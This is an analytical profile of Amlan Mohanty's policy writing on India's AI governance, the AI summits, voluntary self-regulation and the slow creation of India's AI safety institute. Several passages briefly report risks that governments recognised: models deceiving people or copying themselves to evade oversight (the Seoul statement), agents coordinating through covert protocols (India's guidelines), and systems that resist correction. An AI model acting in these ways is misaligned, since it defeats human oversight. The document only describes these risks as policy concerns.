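# Amlan Mohanty on India's Role in Global AI Governance and the AI Summits

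## Who Amlan Mohanty is and which forums he writes about

Amlan Mohanty is an Indian technology lawyer and policy researcher who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and about India's part in the international meetings where they discuss it. He argues that India can speak on AI for the Global South (the political grouping of developing countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania) because it deploys AI widely and regulates it lightly. He also argues that India needs more expertise inside government and a coherent policy at home to be credible in that role.

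Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu (2024) made both points in *India's AI Strategy*, a short essay for Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They based the first on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and companies build their own services. Examples in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government backgrounder, include Aadhaar (identity), UPI (payments) and DigiLocker (documents). A bank can check a customer's identity through the shared system instead of building its own. Mohanty and Sahu thought this record would lead others to listen to India. They also expected light-touch regulation, which relies on existing laws and voluntary commitments instead of a dedicated AI law, to appeal to governments that did not want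 rich countries' worry about "existential risk" to hold up their development.

On the second point, they saw no coherent strategy for regulating AI in India. They gave the example of deepfakes, convincing fake images or recordings of real people, which the government had answered with ad hoc advisories and legal threats while the problem continued. Nine months later, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) examined this domestic weakness in more detail in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drawing on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. Several interviewees doubted that the government could make new AI rules work. They thought it lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, gave unclear or late guidance, and enforced rules inconsistently. Among other remedies, Mohanty and Sahu proposed a national AI safety institute, a state-backed body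 that tests AI models and advises government on their risks.

### From Google to Anthropic

Mohanty lists his main interests on his personal website as privacy, online platforms and AI. He earned his law degree at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru and has since taught courses there as a visiting professor, including one on AI policy. Early in his career, he worked at Indian law firms and helped the government develop policies on digital privacy, online content and telecoms, according to the Carnegie Endowment's older profile of him.

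He worked on public policy at Google from 2018 to 2022. CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026) gives these dates and describes him as an adviser, while the Carnegie Endowment's later profile, *Amlan Mohanty*, describes him as the head of the company's Indian policy and government relations work, which covered responsible AI as well as privacy and online platforms. In either role, he presented a large American technology company's positions to Indian officials, which is close to his current job.

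After Google he held several posts at once, and they overlap enough that a strict sequence would mislead:

- **Carnegie India.** He was first a nonresident research fellow and then a fellow leading its work on AI policy. His essays on India and global AI governance start in February 2024, and he was still a fellow two years later.
- **NITI Aayog.** This is the Indian government's policy think tank, where he was a non-resident fellow.
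- **The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras**, a leading engineering university in Chennai. IIT Madras' *Amlan Mohanty* lists him as an associate research fellow and, in the same line, as an independent consultant.
- **Private consulting.** He ran his own practice, Qualia Consulting, and was a senior adviser to the advisory firm Flint Global. He described the work as telling clients what was happening in technology policy and how to navigate it.

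In July 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) formed a committee, with Mohanty as a member, to write the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the country's non-binding framework for AI. *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the Press Information Bureau's press release for the launch on 5 November 2025, names eleven people on the committee and lists Mohanty as a NITI Aayog fellow. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, was the chairman. The other members included civil servants, a Microsoft researcher, a partner in a law firm and the co-founder of a software think tank.

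In April 2026 he left the think tanks for Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to become its head of policy and external affairs in India. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, an article in the Indian daily *The Pioneer*, lists him as the second of three senior hires there in seven months, after a managing director and before a head of applied AI. The same article reports that India made up 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025. The company also wants the Indian government as a partner. In December 2026 it announced a laboratory in India to apply AI to citizen services and scientific research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reports that government portals could be among the first projects, and that much of Anthropic's existing work in India is with the government.

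### What he wrote in which capacity

Mohanty makes most of his argument about India's role abroad in four texts he wrote in 2024 as a researcher at Carnegie India. He wrote the February essay and the November paper with Sahu, the March essay alone, and the June essay with Tejas Bharadwaj, another Carnegie India analyst. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions, so the views are the authors' own. But the work had some connection to the government, since the February and March essays grew out of the December 2023 Global Technology Summit, which Carnegie India held jointly with India's Ministry of External Affairs.

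The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are a government document, so no sentence in them can be attributed to Mohanty alone. An earlier subcommittee had produced a draft, on which the ministry received more than 2,500 public submissions. The drafting committee had to review those comments and write the final framework. Still, the guidelines overlap heavily with his research. In November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu had advised against a comprehensive AI law for the time being. They wanted a review of gaps in existing statutes, voluntary commitments from companies, and a risk classification based on evidence of harm in India. A year later, the committee recommended all of these. The two lists of risks are also nearly the same, and both include malicious use, algorithmic discrimination, lack of transparency and systemic risks.

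Mohanty and Sahu wanted the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat to coordinate AI policy, while the committee proposed a new AI Governance Group under the Principal Scientific Adviser. They had also suggested a new regulator to enforce India's main internet statute and oversee AI, whereas the committee left enforcement to the existing sector regulators. But the committee's view that India's approach "could benefit countries in the Global South" does not independently confirm what Mohanty had argued since February 2024, because he helped to write it.

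Mohanty's role in drafting India's AI framework matters most for an interview he gave on 19 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. In *India Charts Middle Path on AI Rules as Model for Global South* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he described India's approach as a "light-touch, agile, flexible framework" and suggested that other developing countries could follow its example. ANI mentioned his NITI Aayog and Carnegie India fellowships but not his place on the drafting committee, so a reader would have taken him for an outside analyst. The interview is good evidence of what the people behind the policy wanted from it, but weaker evidence that the policy works.

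Mohanty now represents a company with products to sell in India, so he has different interests behind him than he did as a researcher. In the statement announcing his move, he praised Anthropic's "safety-first approach to building AI, which aligns with my personal values", as quoted in Inshorts' *Anthropic hires tech lawyer Amlan Mohanty to lead policy in India*. CIO Insider reports that he also said successful initiatives in India could carry over to the rest of the world, which is close to what he had argued as a researcher. He doesn't mention the AI summits in either report of the statement, so the reports don't show whether his views on them have changed.

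This affects how much weight particular claims can bear, such as those about access to AI, though it doesn't make his research wrong. In the February interview, Mohanty said governments would struggle to agree on fair access to advanced chips, data and the most capable AI models. Two months later he joined Anthropic, which makes such models and decides who may use them, within limits set by the US government. Lakshmi T recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't apply the restriction selectively, so it shut both down for everyone for almost three weeks.

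### The forums: GPAI and the AI summits

Mohanty (2024), in *Why We Need a Global AI Compact*, named five forums where world leaders were working towards a common agreement on AI: the G7 group of rich democracies, the G20, the AI Safety Summit, the United Nations, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). His proposed compact would set common standards and ethical principles and spread access to compute, the processing power (mainly specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. He reported that delegates from the Global South feared a shortage of compute, as well as export controls and licensing rules that could worsen it.

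Mohanty then gave the G20 the job of representing the Global South, because the African Union was a permanent member and Brazil held the presidency. GPAI would do the more technical job of aligning countries' frameworks for data governance and responsible AI. Engineering and standards bodies would also take part, and specialised forums might follow for subjects such as military AI. He gave the AI Safety Summit no task of its own, although it and its successors became the main venue for the Indian diplomacy he went on to discuss.

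GPAI is an intergovernmental body with a standing membership and a rotating chair. India was a founding member in 2020 and hosted the GPAI summit in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December 2023. Sources differ on whether India was already chair at the time. Chambers' legal guide *India's initiatives on regulating artificial intelligence* describes India as both host and chair, whereas *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023), which the Mumbai think tank Gateway House published a week after the summit, describes India as still preparing to take the chair in 2024.

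The AI summit series is more loosely organized, with no fixed membership and a large say for each host over the subject. Governments have hosted four meetings, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and a fifth is due in Geneva in 2027. The first meeting was about frontier models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) adopts the British government's definition of frontier models as general-purpose AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition changes as the technology advances, so the models that worried the delegates at Bletchley Park would not count as frontier models now. By the fourth meeting, the Indian hosts had turned the agenda towards development and everyday use. The official titles reflect this shift, changing from "Safety" to "Action"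 to "Impact".

| Date | Meeting | Host | India's role | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Participant and signatory | Bletchley Declaration |
| December 2023 | GPAI summit, New Delhi | India | Host | GPAI ministerial declaration |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Participant; joined a separate ministerial statement | Seoul Declaration |
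| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France | Co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Host | AI Impact Summit Declaration |

A small group of leaders issued the main declaration at Seoul, and Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) list India among the notable absentees in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection on the summits. India did join the ministerial statement, which more countries supported. ORF America's *India's AI Strategy* calls India a co-host of the Paris summit with the French government, though the usual term is co-chair.

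Three of the documents are easy to confuse because they are named after the Indian capital. G20 leaders signed a declaration in New Delhi in 2023 that favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. The GPAI ministers' text of that December is also known as the New Delhi Declaration, and people often shorten the name of the 2026 summit's text to the Delhi Declaration. A different group of governments endorsed each text, so support for one does not show support for another.

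The documents in the table are political promises, not treaties, so a government that endorses one can drop it later without legal consequence. The pledges that AI companies made at Seoul and New Delhi are voluntary too. Bharadwaj, in his essay for the 2026 collection, judged that the leading AI countries had little interest in a global watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such promises can still have effects. After Bletchley, several governments set up AI safety institutes, though no treaty required them to. But a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do, and hosting a summit gives India no authority over the countries that attend.

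Within India, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* are also recommendations. The binding rules are still those in the statutes the guidelines refer to, such as the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the data protection law of 2023.

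## The 2023 meetings and the governance model India offered developing countries

India's government endorsed three international texts on AI in late 2023: the G20 leaders' declaration in September, the Bletchley Declaration in November and the GPAI ministers' declaration in December. In a February 2024 essay, Mohanty and Sahu took the G20 and GPAI texts as signs that India had succeeded in conveying abroad its message that governments should encourage AI and use it for public welfare. They cited the Bletchley Declaration to show that Indian policymakers were also alert to the risks.

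The G20's "pro-innovation" wording doesn't show that the group preferred India's way of regulating, because governments with different approaches could accept it. India held the presidency, but China also signed, less than a month after its binding rules on generative AI took effect. So did the European Union, which was then negotiating a comprehensive AI law. Neither changed its approach after signing.

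At Bletchley Park, India's minister said that innovation should not get ahead of regulation, and India signed the declaration on the safety risks of frontier models. The minister's remark is hard to reconcile with the government's position at home. In April 2023, the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Two years after Bletchley, the IT ministry's top civil servant described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" (quoted in Sinha, 2025, *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*). Mohanty and Sahu reported the minister's words but did not explain what regulation India had in mind.

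### What GPAI members agreed about access

India used the phrase "collaborative AI" at the GPAI summit. Mohanty and Sahu described it as an agreement among member states to promote fair access to AI resources for the developing world. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved on 13 December, is narrower. In it, the ministers "support the intention of India" to promote collaborative AI through projects on access to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, but they do not commit any member to supplying these resources.

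The access was also only "among GPAI Members". Sharma and Ramann (2023), in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, a Carnegie India commentary from the month before, counted only four Global South countries among the 29 members, so most of the developing world was outside the arrangement. Elsewhere in the declaration, the ministers supported building skills and infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and promised to seek more members there, but they committed no money and set no deadline for either.

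Mohanty and Sahu's version is closer to how the Indian government presented the result. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, told reporters during the summit that the declaration sought to make AI's benefits available to all countries, including the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

According to the declaration, Japan was GPAI's lead chair for 2023 and India was the incoming support chair. India therefore hosted the summit at the end of Japan's year as chair, then led GPAI in 2024.

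In December 2023 the ministers pledged to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". In July 2024 they met again in New Delhi and merged its work with that of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. Under their declaration (GPAI, 2024), all OECD members joined on an equal footing and the partnership kept the GPAI name. The ministers mentioned digital divides between countries in the declaration, but not "collaborative AI" or shared computing. Mohanty does not seem to have written about the merger.

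### Why light-touch rules might appeal to other countries

Mohanty and Sahu's case for India as a model has four steps:

1. India has brought digital technology to a very large population, and the World Bank has praised its use of digital public infrastructure to give more people access to finance.
2. Developing countries want similar benefits from AI. India's own projects include detecting diseases, raising farm productivity and serving people in more languages.
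3. They don't want rich countries' "obsession" with existential risk to slow them down.
4. So India's light-touch approach is likely to appeal to them.

India's record in identity and payments shows that its institutions can get a technology to hundreds of millions of people, but it isn't evidence that private AI products do little harm under light rules.

Mohanty and Sahu offered little evidence for their claim about what other countries want. They named no government that had complained about existential risk. Their closest evidence was that policymakers from around the world had praised India's governance model at the Global Technology Summit, which the Indian government co-hosted. Brazil, one of the largest countries in the Global South, fits their claim poorly. Mohanty and Sahu themselves reported in their November 2024 paper that it was considering a binding law that sorts AI systems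 by risk. A government can think that talk of extinction is a distraction and still want strict rules on deepfakes or biased hiring software.

Sharma and Ramann had seen the same opportunity for India three months before the essay. But India had relatively little AI infrastructure and no settled position, and they thought it should define its own approach before helping to write common rules for others.

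Much of Mohanty and Sahu's practical advice addressed these gaps. They worried about the shortage of well-organised data in Indian languages, which leaves AI systems biased. They wanted the government to make more content available digitally and to share data with other countries. They also expected expensive chips, scarce skilled labour and a concentrated market to hold India back on compute. They suggested first measuring the country's computing capacity and future needs, to help the government decide which chips to subsidise and make at home.

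Mohanty and Sahu declined to choose between small open-source models built for particular jobs and large proprietary ones, most of which came from abroad. Some technologists thought small models would suit India's applications, while others preferred closed systems for military use. India had encouraged open-source software in government since 2014, and Mohanty and Sahu left open whether that policy should extend to AI.

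The government has since spent heavily in all three areas. By August 2025 it was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at subsidised rates. It was also supporting four startups to develop Indian models, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Its data platform held 1,500 datasets then and more than 9,500 by February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau issued its backgrounder on the guidelines. These figures don't show how much anyone has built with these resources.

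Events soon supported the essay's claim that India had no coherent strategy for regulating AI. In March 2024, weeks after the essay came out, the IT ministry issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models. It replaced the advisory after sharp criticism. An official later told Mohanty and Sahu that a different agency had been behind the first version. They also found officials who thought the ministry was doing too little about AI's risks. So the ministry preferred light-touch regulation, but the rest of the government had not settled on it when Mohanty and Sahu were recommending it to other countries.

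### The November 2024 interviews

In the November paper, Mohanty and Sahu set out what Indian regulation should cover. They began with thirteen kinds of risk, from harmful content to superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), and picked five categories as most relevant to regulators. These were malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk and loss of control, by which they meant too little human oversight of autonomous systems. Their example of this was a Spanish police algorithm that rated a woman as safe from her husband, who then killed her.

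That example involves officials relying on a bad prediction, whereas AI safety researchers more often use "loss of control" for systems that pursue their own ends and resist correction. Mohanty and Sahu put the nearest equivalent under superintelligence, which they left out of the five. They saw no pressing need for new rules on existential threats, so they recommended none at this stage.

They asked for evidence of harm before India wrote new rules, a position that is hard to defend given their own definitions. Following a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they defined risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They also quoted a legal expert who wanted regulation to respond to risk because responding to harm means acting after it has happened. Requiring evidence works for biased hiring, where regulators can learn from cases as they accumulate,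 but evidence of a catastrophe that might happen only once would come too late. A practical defence is that most of the largest models came from abroad, so Indian rules would have had limited reach over their developers.

Mohanty and Sahu also counted going without AI as a risk, an idea they took from researchers in the Global South. On this view, a country that delays a diagnostic tool harms the patients it would have helped. To show the stakes, they cited a government expectation that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, and a study for Google, which sells AI, that forecast at least 33.8 trillion rupees (about $400 billion) of economic value by 2030. They conceded that the rights people lose when regulation comes late are difficult to quantify, and they gave no figure for that harm.

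They recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months, with companies adopting non-binding commitments. They thought binding rules would be costly. They also rejected co-regulation, in which the government develops or endorses the standards that companies follow, because it had a poor record in India. In online gaming, for example, the government had turned down several industry proposals, which left a regulatory gap. They did want legal powers in reserve, alongside the safety institute, so that the government could act quickly if markets failed.

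Seventeen interviews can show which arguments people close to Indian AI policy were making. Anonymity probably made them franker, since few officials would blame another agency for a failed advisory under their own names. It also prevents readers from checking what an executive's employer stood to gain. But a sample this small, chosen by Mohanty and Sahu, can't show how common a view was. They reported "broad agreement" that India didn't need a comprehensive AI law for now, but gave no numbers for any group.

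Agreement that self-regulation is sensible isn't evidence that it works, and several interviewees doubted that it would. One objected to letting people who profit from AI decide its future. All seventeen worked on AI policy in India, so we can't learn from the interviews whether Kenya or Indonesia would want the Indian model.

### From self-regulation to the national guidelines

Mohanty gave self-regulation a fuller defence in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, a report for the Centre for Responsible AI. IIT Madras announced the report on 24 April 2025, about three months before the government formed the committee that wrote the guidelines (WSAI, *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*, 2025). Mohanty again relied on anonymous interviews, this time with more than a dozen experts. He disclosed that he consulted for organisations that could benefit from the findings.

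Under his strict definition, companies must join freely, courts can't enforce the commitments, and breaking one brings no civil or criminal penalty. In November he and Sahu had called self-regulation a good starting point, but he now described it as a comprehensive way of reducing risk, not a precursor to binding rules. The exception was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which he thought would probably need binding rules. He still saw no need to intervene on superintelligence, because the risks were unclear and there was no "tangible evidence of harm".

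Mohanty wanted the government to start the process and then reward companies that joined, for instance with public contracts, grants and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision. He didn't expect companies to behave well out of goodwill. But this approach doesn't fit his definition well, since a company that depends on government contracts would have little choice about joining.

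In place of legal penalties he proposed six sources of pressure:

- public transparency reports
- changes to companies' internal policies
- certification against a standard
- monitoring by competitors and civil society
- technical designs that build a rule into the product
- hearings before regulators or parliamentary committees

The November 2025 guidelines include the same six. They also include the six categories of risk in his report, which are the earlier five plus national security. Ravindran, the committee's chairman, had commented on a draft of the report.

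The committee went further than Mohanty on loss of control. It warned that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols, and it recommended human review at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in algorithmic trading, it suggested automatic circuit breakers. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report harm without fear of penalties. But one of its seven guiding principles is "innovation over restraint", and new laws come last in its timetable.

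The guidelines came out a year after Mohanty and Sahu recommended six to twelve months of self-regulation. The committee set no new end date for self-regulation, but expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matured. India still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India*, though the government has been more willing to use binding rules against deepfakes. In 2026 it amended its internet rules to require faster removal of harmful synthetic content.

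Six days after the launch, Mohanty compared the guidelines with the EU's AI Act for the German broadcaster DW. Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, quotes him under the misspelt name "Amal Mohanty". He said the EU imposes strict obligations according to risk, whereas India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" and so leaves developers freer to innovate. The two approaches do differ in legal force, but the Indian committee also wants to classify AI systems by risk.

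Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told DW that a startup in Bengaluru could launch an AI loan-approval system faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's rules. But a faulty system could wrongly deny people credit, and a year earlier Mohanty and Sahu had listed lending and credit scoring among the uses that are generally "high-risk".

### The objection that nobody enforces voluntary rules

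Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity specialist, told DW that companies would face no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines, and that India needed a dedicated AI law. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, discussed the record of self-regulation. She cited corruption in India's old Medical Council, which had overseen the medical profession, and a review of the AI pledges that American companies made to the White House. The review found progress on technical measures such as watermarking but failures on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent.

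Malhotra thought voluntary commitments could work under conditions such as a competitive market, independent audits and compulsory incident reporting. India's competition authority had found that a few large companies dominated several levels of the country's AI market, so customers may have no alternative supplier. She also objected that the guidelines leave complaints procedures to the companies deploying AI and don't specify the process or the remedies.

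The committee's guidelines list market concentration as a source of systemic risk, as Malhotra acknowledged, although they do little more than mention it. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research firm where Malhotra works, therefore overstated her criticism when she told DW that the guidelines contain no discussion of it. Her complaint that they omit job losses and environmental harm is fairer. Mohanty and Sahu had included both in their original thirteen risks.

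Mohanty does not appear to have answered these critics directly. His closest reply is in the self-regulation report, which came out before the guidelines. He acknowledged that holding companies to account without legal enforcement is a "central challenge" and proposed the incentives and the six sources of pressure to address it. He also described a tacit understanding that the government was watching and would bring in binding rules if self-regulation failed.

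That threat would be more credible if Mohanty or the committee had specified what level of harm or non-compliance would trigger a law. Much of the evidence of either would also come from transparency and incident reports that companies file voluntarily, and a company with something to hide has good reason not to file them.

The state's weak capacity to enforce new rules gave Mohanty and Sahu a better argument against legislating early. But the same weakness affects the existing laws that the committee relies on. India's laws against using deepfakes to impersonate people, for example, protect victims only if the police and courts act on them. The committee conceded that everything depends on predictable and timely enforcement, but Sinha complains that it offered almost nothing on how to achieve that.

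The problem grows when other countries copy the model. The incentives Mohanty describes work because India has large public contracts and subsidised computing to offer. Even so, companies told him that they had "commitment fatigue" and struggled to adapt their products to each country's requirements. A smaller developing country would have less to offer. If companies ignored its voluntary code, it would need the laws that the Indian model puts off.

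## The Seoul summit and the case for an Indian AI safety institute

Mohanty's main remedy for the Indian state's lack of technical expertise was a national AI safety institute. He and Tejas Bharadwaj first proposed one in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, where governments agreed to connect the institutes that several of them had recently set up.

India endorsed only one of the AI Seoul Summit's two main texts. The other, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), came from the leaders of the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They attached a statement of intent on AI safety science, expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network" whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together.

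The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) followed a day later, on 22 May. It came from ministers of 27 countries, including India, and a representative of the EU. They planned to share best practices and test data through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and wanted tests to take account of different languages and cultures. But they didn't propose a network. India had therefore promised general cooperation on safety without joining the group that intended to organise the work.

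The ministers also recognised that some models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. India's government thus acknowledged dangers from autonomous systems. Six months later, Mohanty and Sahu largely left these dangers out of their priorities for Indian regulation.

### The June 2024 essay

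Mohanty and Bharadwaj traced the idea of AI safety institutes to the Bletchley Park summit. Until then, governments had usually depended on companies to brief them about the dangers of their own products. At Bletchley, participating companies agreed to independent testing, and Britain set up an institute that could do some of it. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU had created institutes too.

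These bodies differ in their host institutions and their powers. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standard-setting agency, while Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act. The British institute has no regulatory powers, so it needs companies to cooperate.

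Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought the network would succeed only if the institutes' frameworks were "interoperable", or able to work together despite these differences. Otherwise a company might have to repeat similar tests in every country where it sells a model, and an official in New Delhi couldn't safely rely on a result from London.

They gave four reasons for India to set up its own institute. It would supply expertise and institutional backing for the safety work already planned under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Companies would probably support it. It could "help counteract burdensome regulation" and make it easier to sell across borders. It would also keep India in the international talks, including the next summit in France.

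The need for expertise is the best supported of these, since several people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed for their November paper also thought the government lacked it. The essay contains no evidence from companies about what they wanted. An institute could also lead to more regulation. Officials who understand a technology may write narrower rules, but an institute that tests models properly will sometimes find serious problems, which then give the government a reason to regulate.

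Mohanty and Bharadwaj also wrote that India had signed up to two texts endorsing the idea of AI safety institutes, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. They were right about Seoul, where ministers affirmed the institutes' "unique role", although they added "other relevant institutions" in the same sentence. But the declaration from the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley doesn't mention them. Governments there agreed to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to develop "relevant public sector capability", which a country could do by hiring a few specialists into a ministry. The British government announced its institute around the time of the summit, which may explain the mistake.

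The error matters because Mohanty and Bharadwaj took India's participation in the Seoul statement as a sign of "political appetite" for an institute at home. Once Bletchley is excluded, their evidence is a single sentence that India could satisfy without creating anything.

### The split in Indian opinion

Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, found less agreement three months later, drawing on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. He was then director of Carnegie India and a colleague of Mohanty's.

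One camp wanted an institute on India's own terms. They hoped other countries in the Global South would follow, so that rich countries would not dominate norm-setting. They also wanted the testing skills the government lacked. The other camp, which included company representatives as well as policymakers, doubted that India needed an institute. Several ministries already had their own views on AI regulation, and the sceptics feared one more bureaucracy. Some wondered whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

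This suggests Mohanty and Bharadwaj were too confident in their prediction about industry. Chaudhuri thought much of the scepticism came from people who saw existing institutes as rule-making bodies. If so, part of it was based on a misunderstanding, since the British institute can't make rules. But companies could still reasonably worry that an Indian body would gain such powers later.

Chaudhuri proposed a different design, which India need not even call an institute. He imagined a centre based in a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects. It would offer laboratories and cheap compute to people working on agriculture, water or health, and technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. Ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

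Both camps would probably have liked his plan, but it has little to do with testing. If a laboratory helps a Kenyan team adapt an open model for farmers, the Indian government still won't know whether a new frontier model can help someone attack a power grid. Chaudhuri wanted the centre to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but he didn't explain which of its activities would do so.

Jameela Sahiba's proposal in *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024) was closer to Mohanty's. Sahiba, who worked at The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, wanted a well-funded advisory body staffed by leading researchers. It would test systems and set standards, focusing particularly on AI use in sectors such as healthcare and finance. She proposed a "hub-and-spoke" structure, in which a central office sets the agenda and universities, companies and civil society groups do much of the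 work.

### What the government set up

The government had consulted outside experts on the institute by December 2024, but it was slow to decide what the institute would be. The MP Derek O'Brien asked whether it would be an adviser and not a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. In MeitY's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the junior minister gave India's place in international AI rankings and a long account of the IndiaAI Mission, but answered neither question.

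The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 (NeGD, *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model*, 2025). The government chose the hub-and-spoke structure and placed the institute inside the IndiaAI Mission (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). Its research would use Indian data and reflect India's languages and social conditions.

In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, companies and other organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline to July. Each partner would set up a "cell" and carry out work that the institute assigned to it. The institute's mandate covers four kinds of work:

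- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and ways of measuring risk
- guidelines and other frameworks for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparation for the next generation of AI systems

None of these gives it power over companies, so on paper the institute is the adviser that O'Brien had asked about.

Most of the institute's known output is research projects. The first eight predate the institute, and MeitY had already listed them in its December 2024 answer. IIT Jodhpur, an engineering university, is working on machine unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. IIT Roorkee is developing synthetic data to reduce bias, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is studying bias in healthcare systems. Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms.

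These are useful subjects for a country that wants to deploy AI widely. But none of the eight titles suggests that anyone is testing whether frontier models could evade human control or help with weapons, the dangers India recognised at Seoul.

The government has also been inconsistent about whether the institute exists. In its 2025 call for partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". In February 2026 PIB, the government's press office, listed it among the new institutions India was creating under its governance guidelines. A month later, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work.

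Yet in the spring, sixteen months after the minister's announcement, the institute still had no permanent director or settled scope. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), a job advertisement with a closing date of 2 June, listed "finalisation of its scope of work" among the director's first duties. The director would also recruit the researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and oversee model testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is unclear whether anyone has since taken the post.

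In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said there were 13 safety projects and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). His remark implies that the institute had still not been formally established. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which runs one of the original eight projects, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", although benchmarks are part of the institute's mandate. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had called for an institute as though India had none.

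Money may be part of the problem. *India AI Mission* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that the government cut its 2025–26 spending estimate for the whole mission from 2,000 crore rupees (20 billion) to 800 crore, then budgeted 1,000 crore for the following year. These figures don't show how much the safety institute received.

The British institute moved much faster, testing five models within about eight months of the Bletchley summit. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had formed in April 2023, and some of the leading AI companies have large offices in London. But Singapore had shown that a government could start with an existing university centre, and India has many such centres.

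### India and the international network

The network proposed at Seoul began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists founding institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none from India.

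India's absence from the Seoul statement of intent doesn't explain why it wasn't a founding member, since Kenya became one without signing the statement, while Germany and Italy signed it and have no separate seats. Kenya's membership also weakened Sahiba's hope, expressed a month earlier, that India would be the first country in the Global South to have such an institute and could act as a bridge to richer countries.

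In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and members now emphasize the science of testing. India didn't belong to the network, but the members planned to hold their next meeting at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

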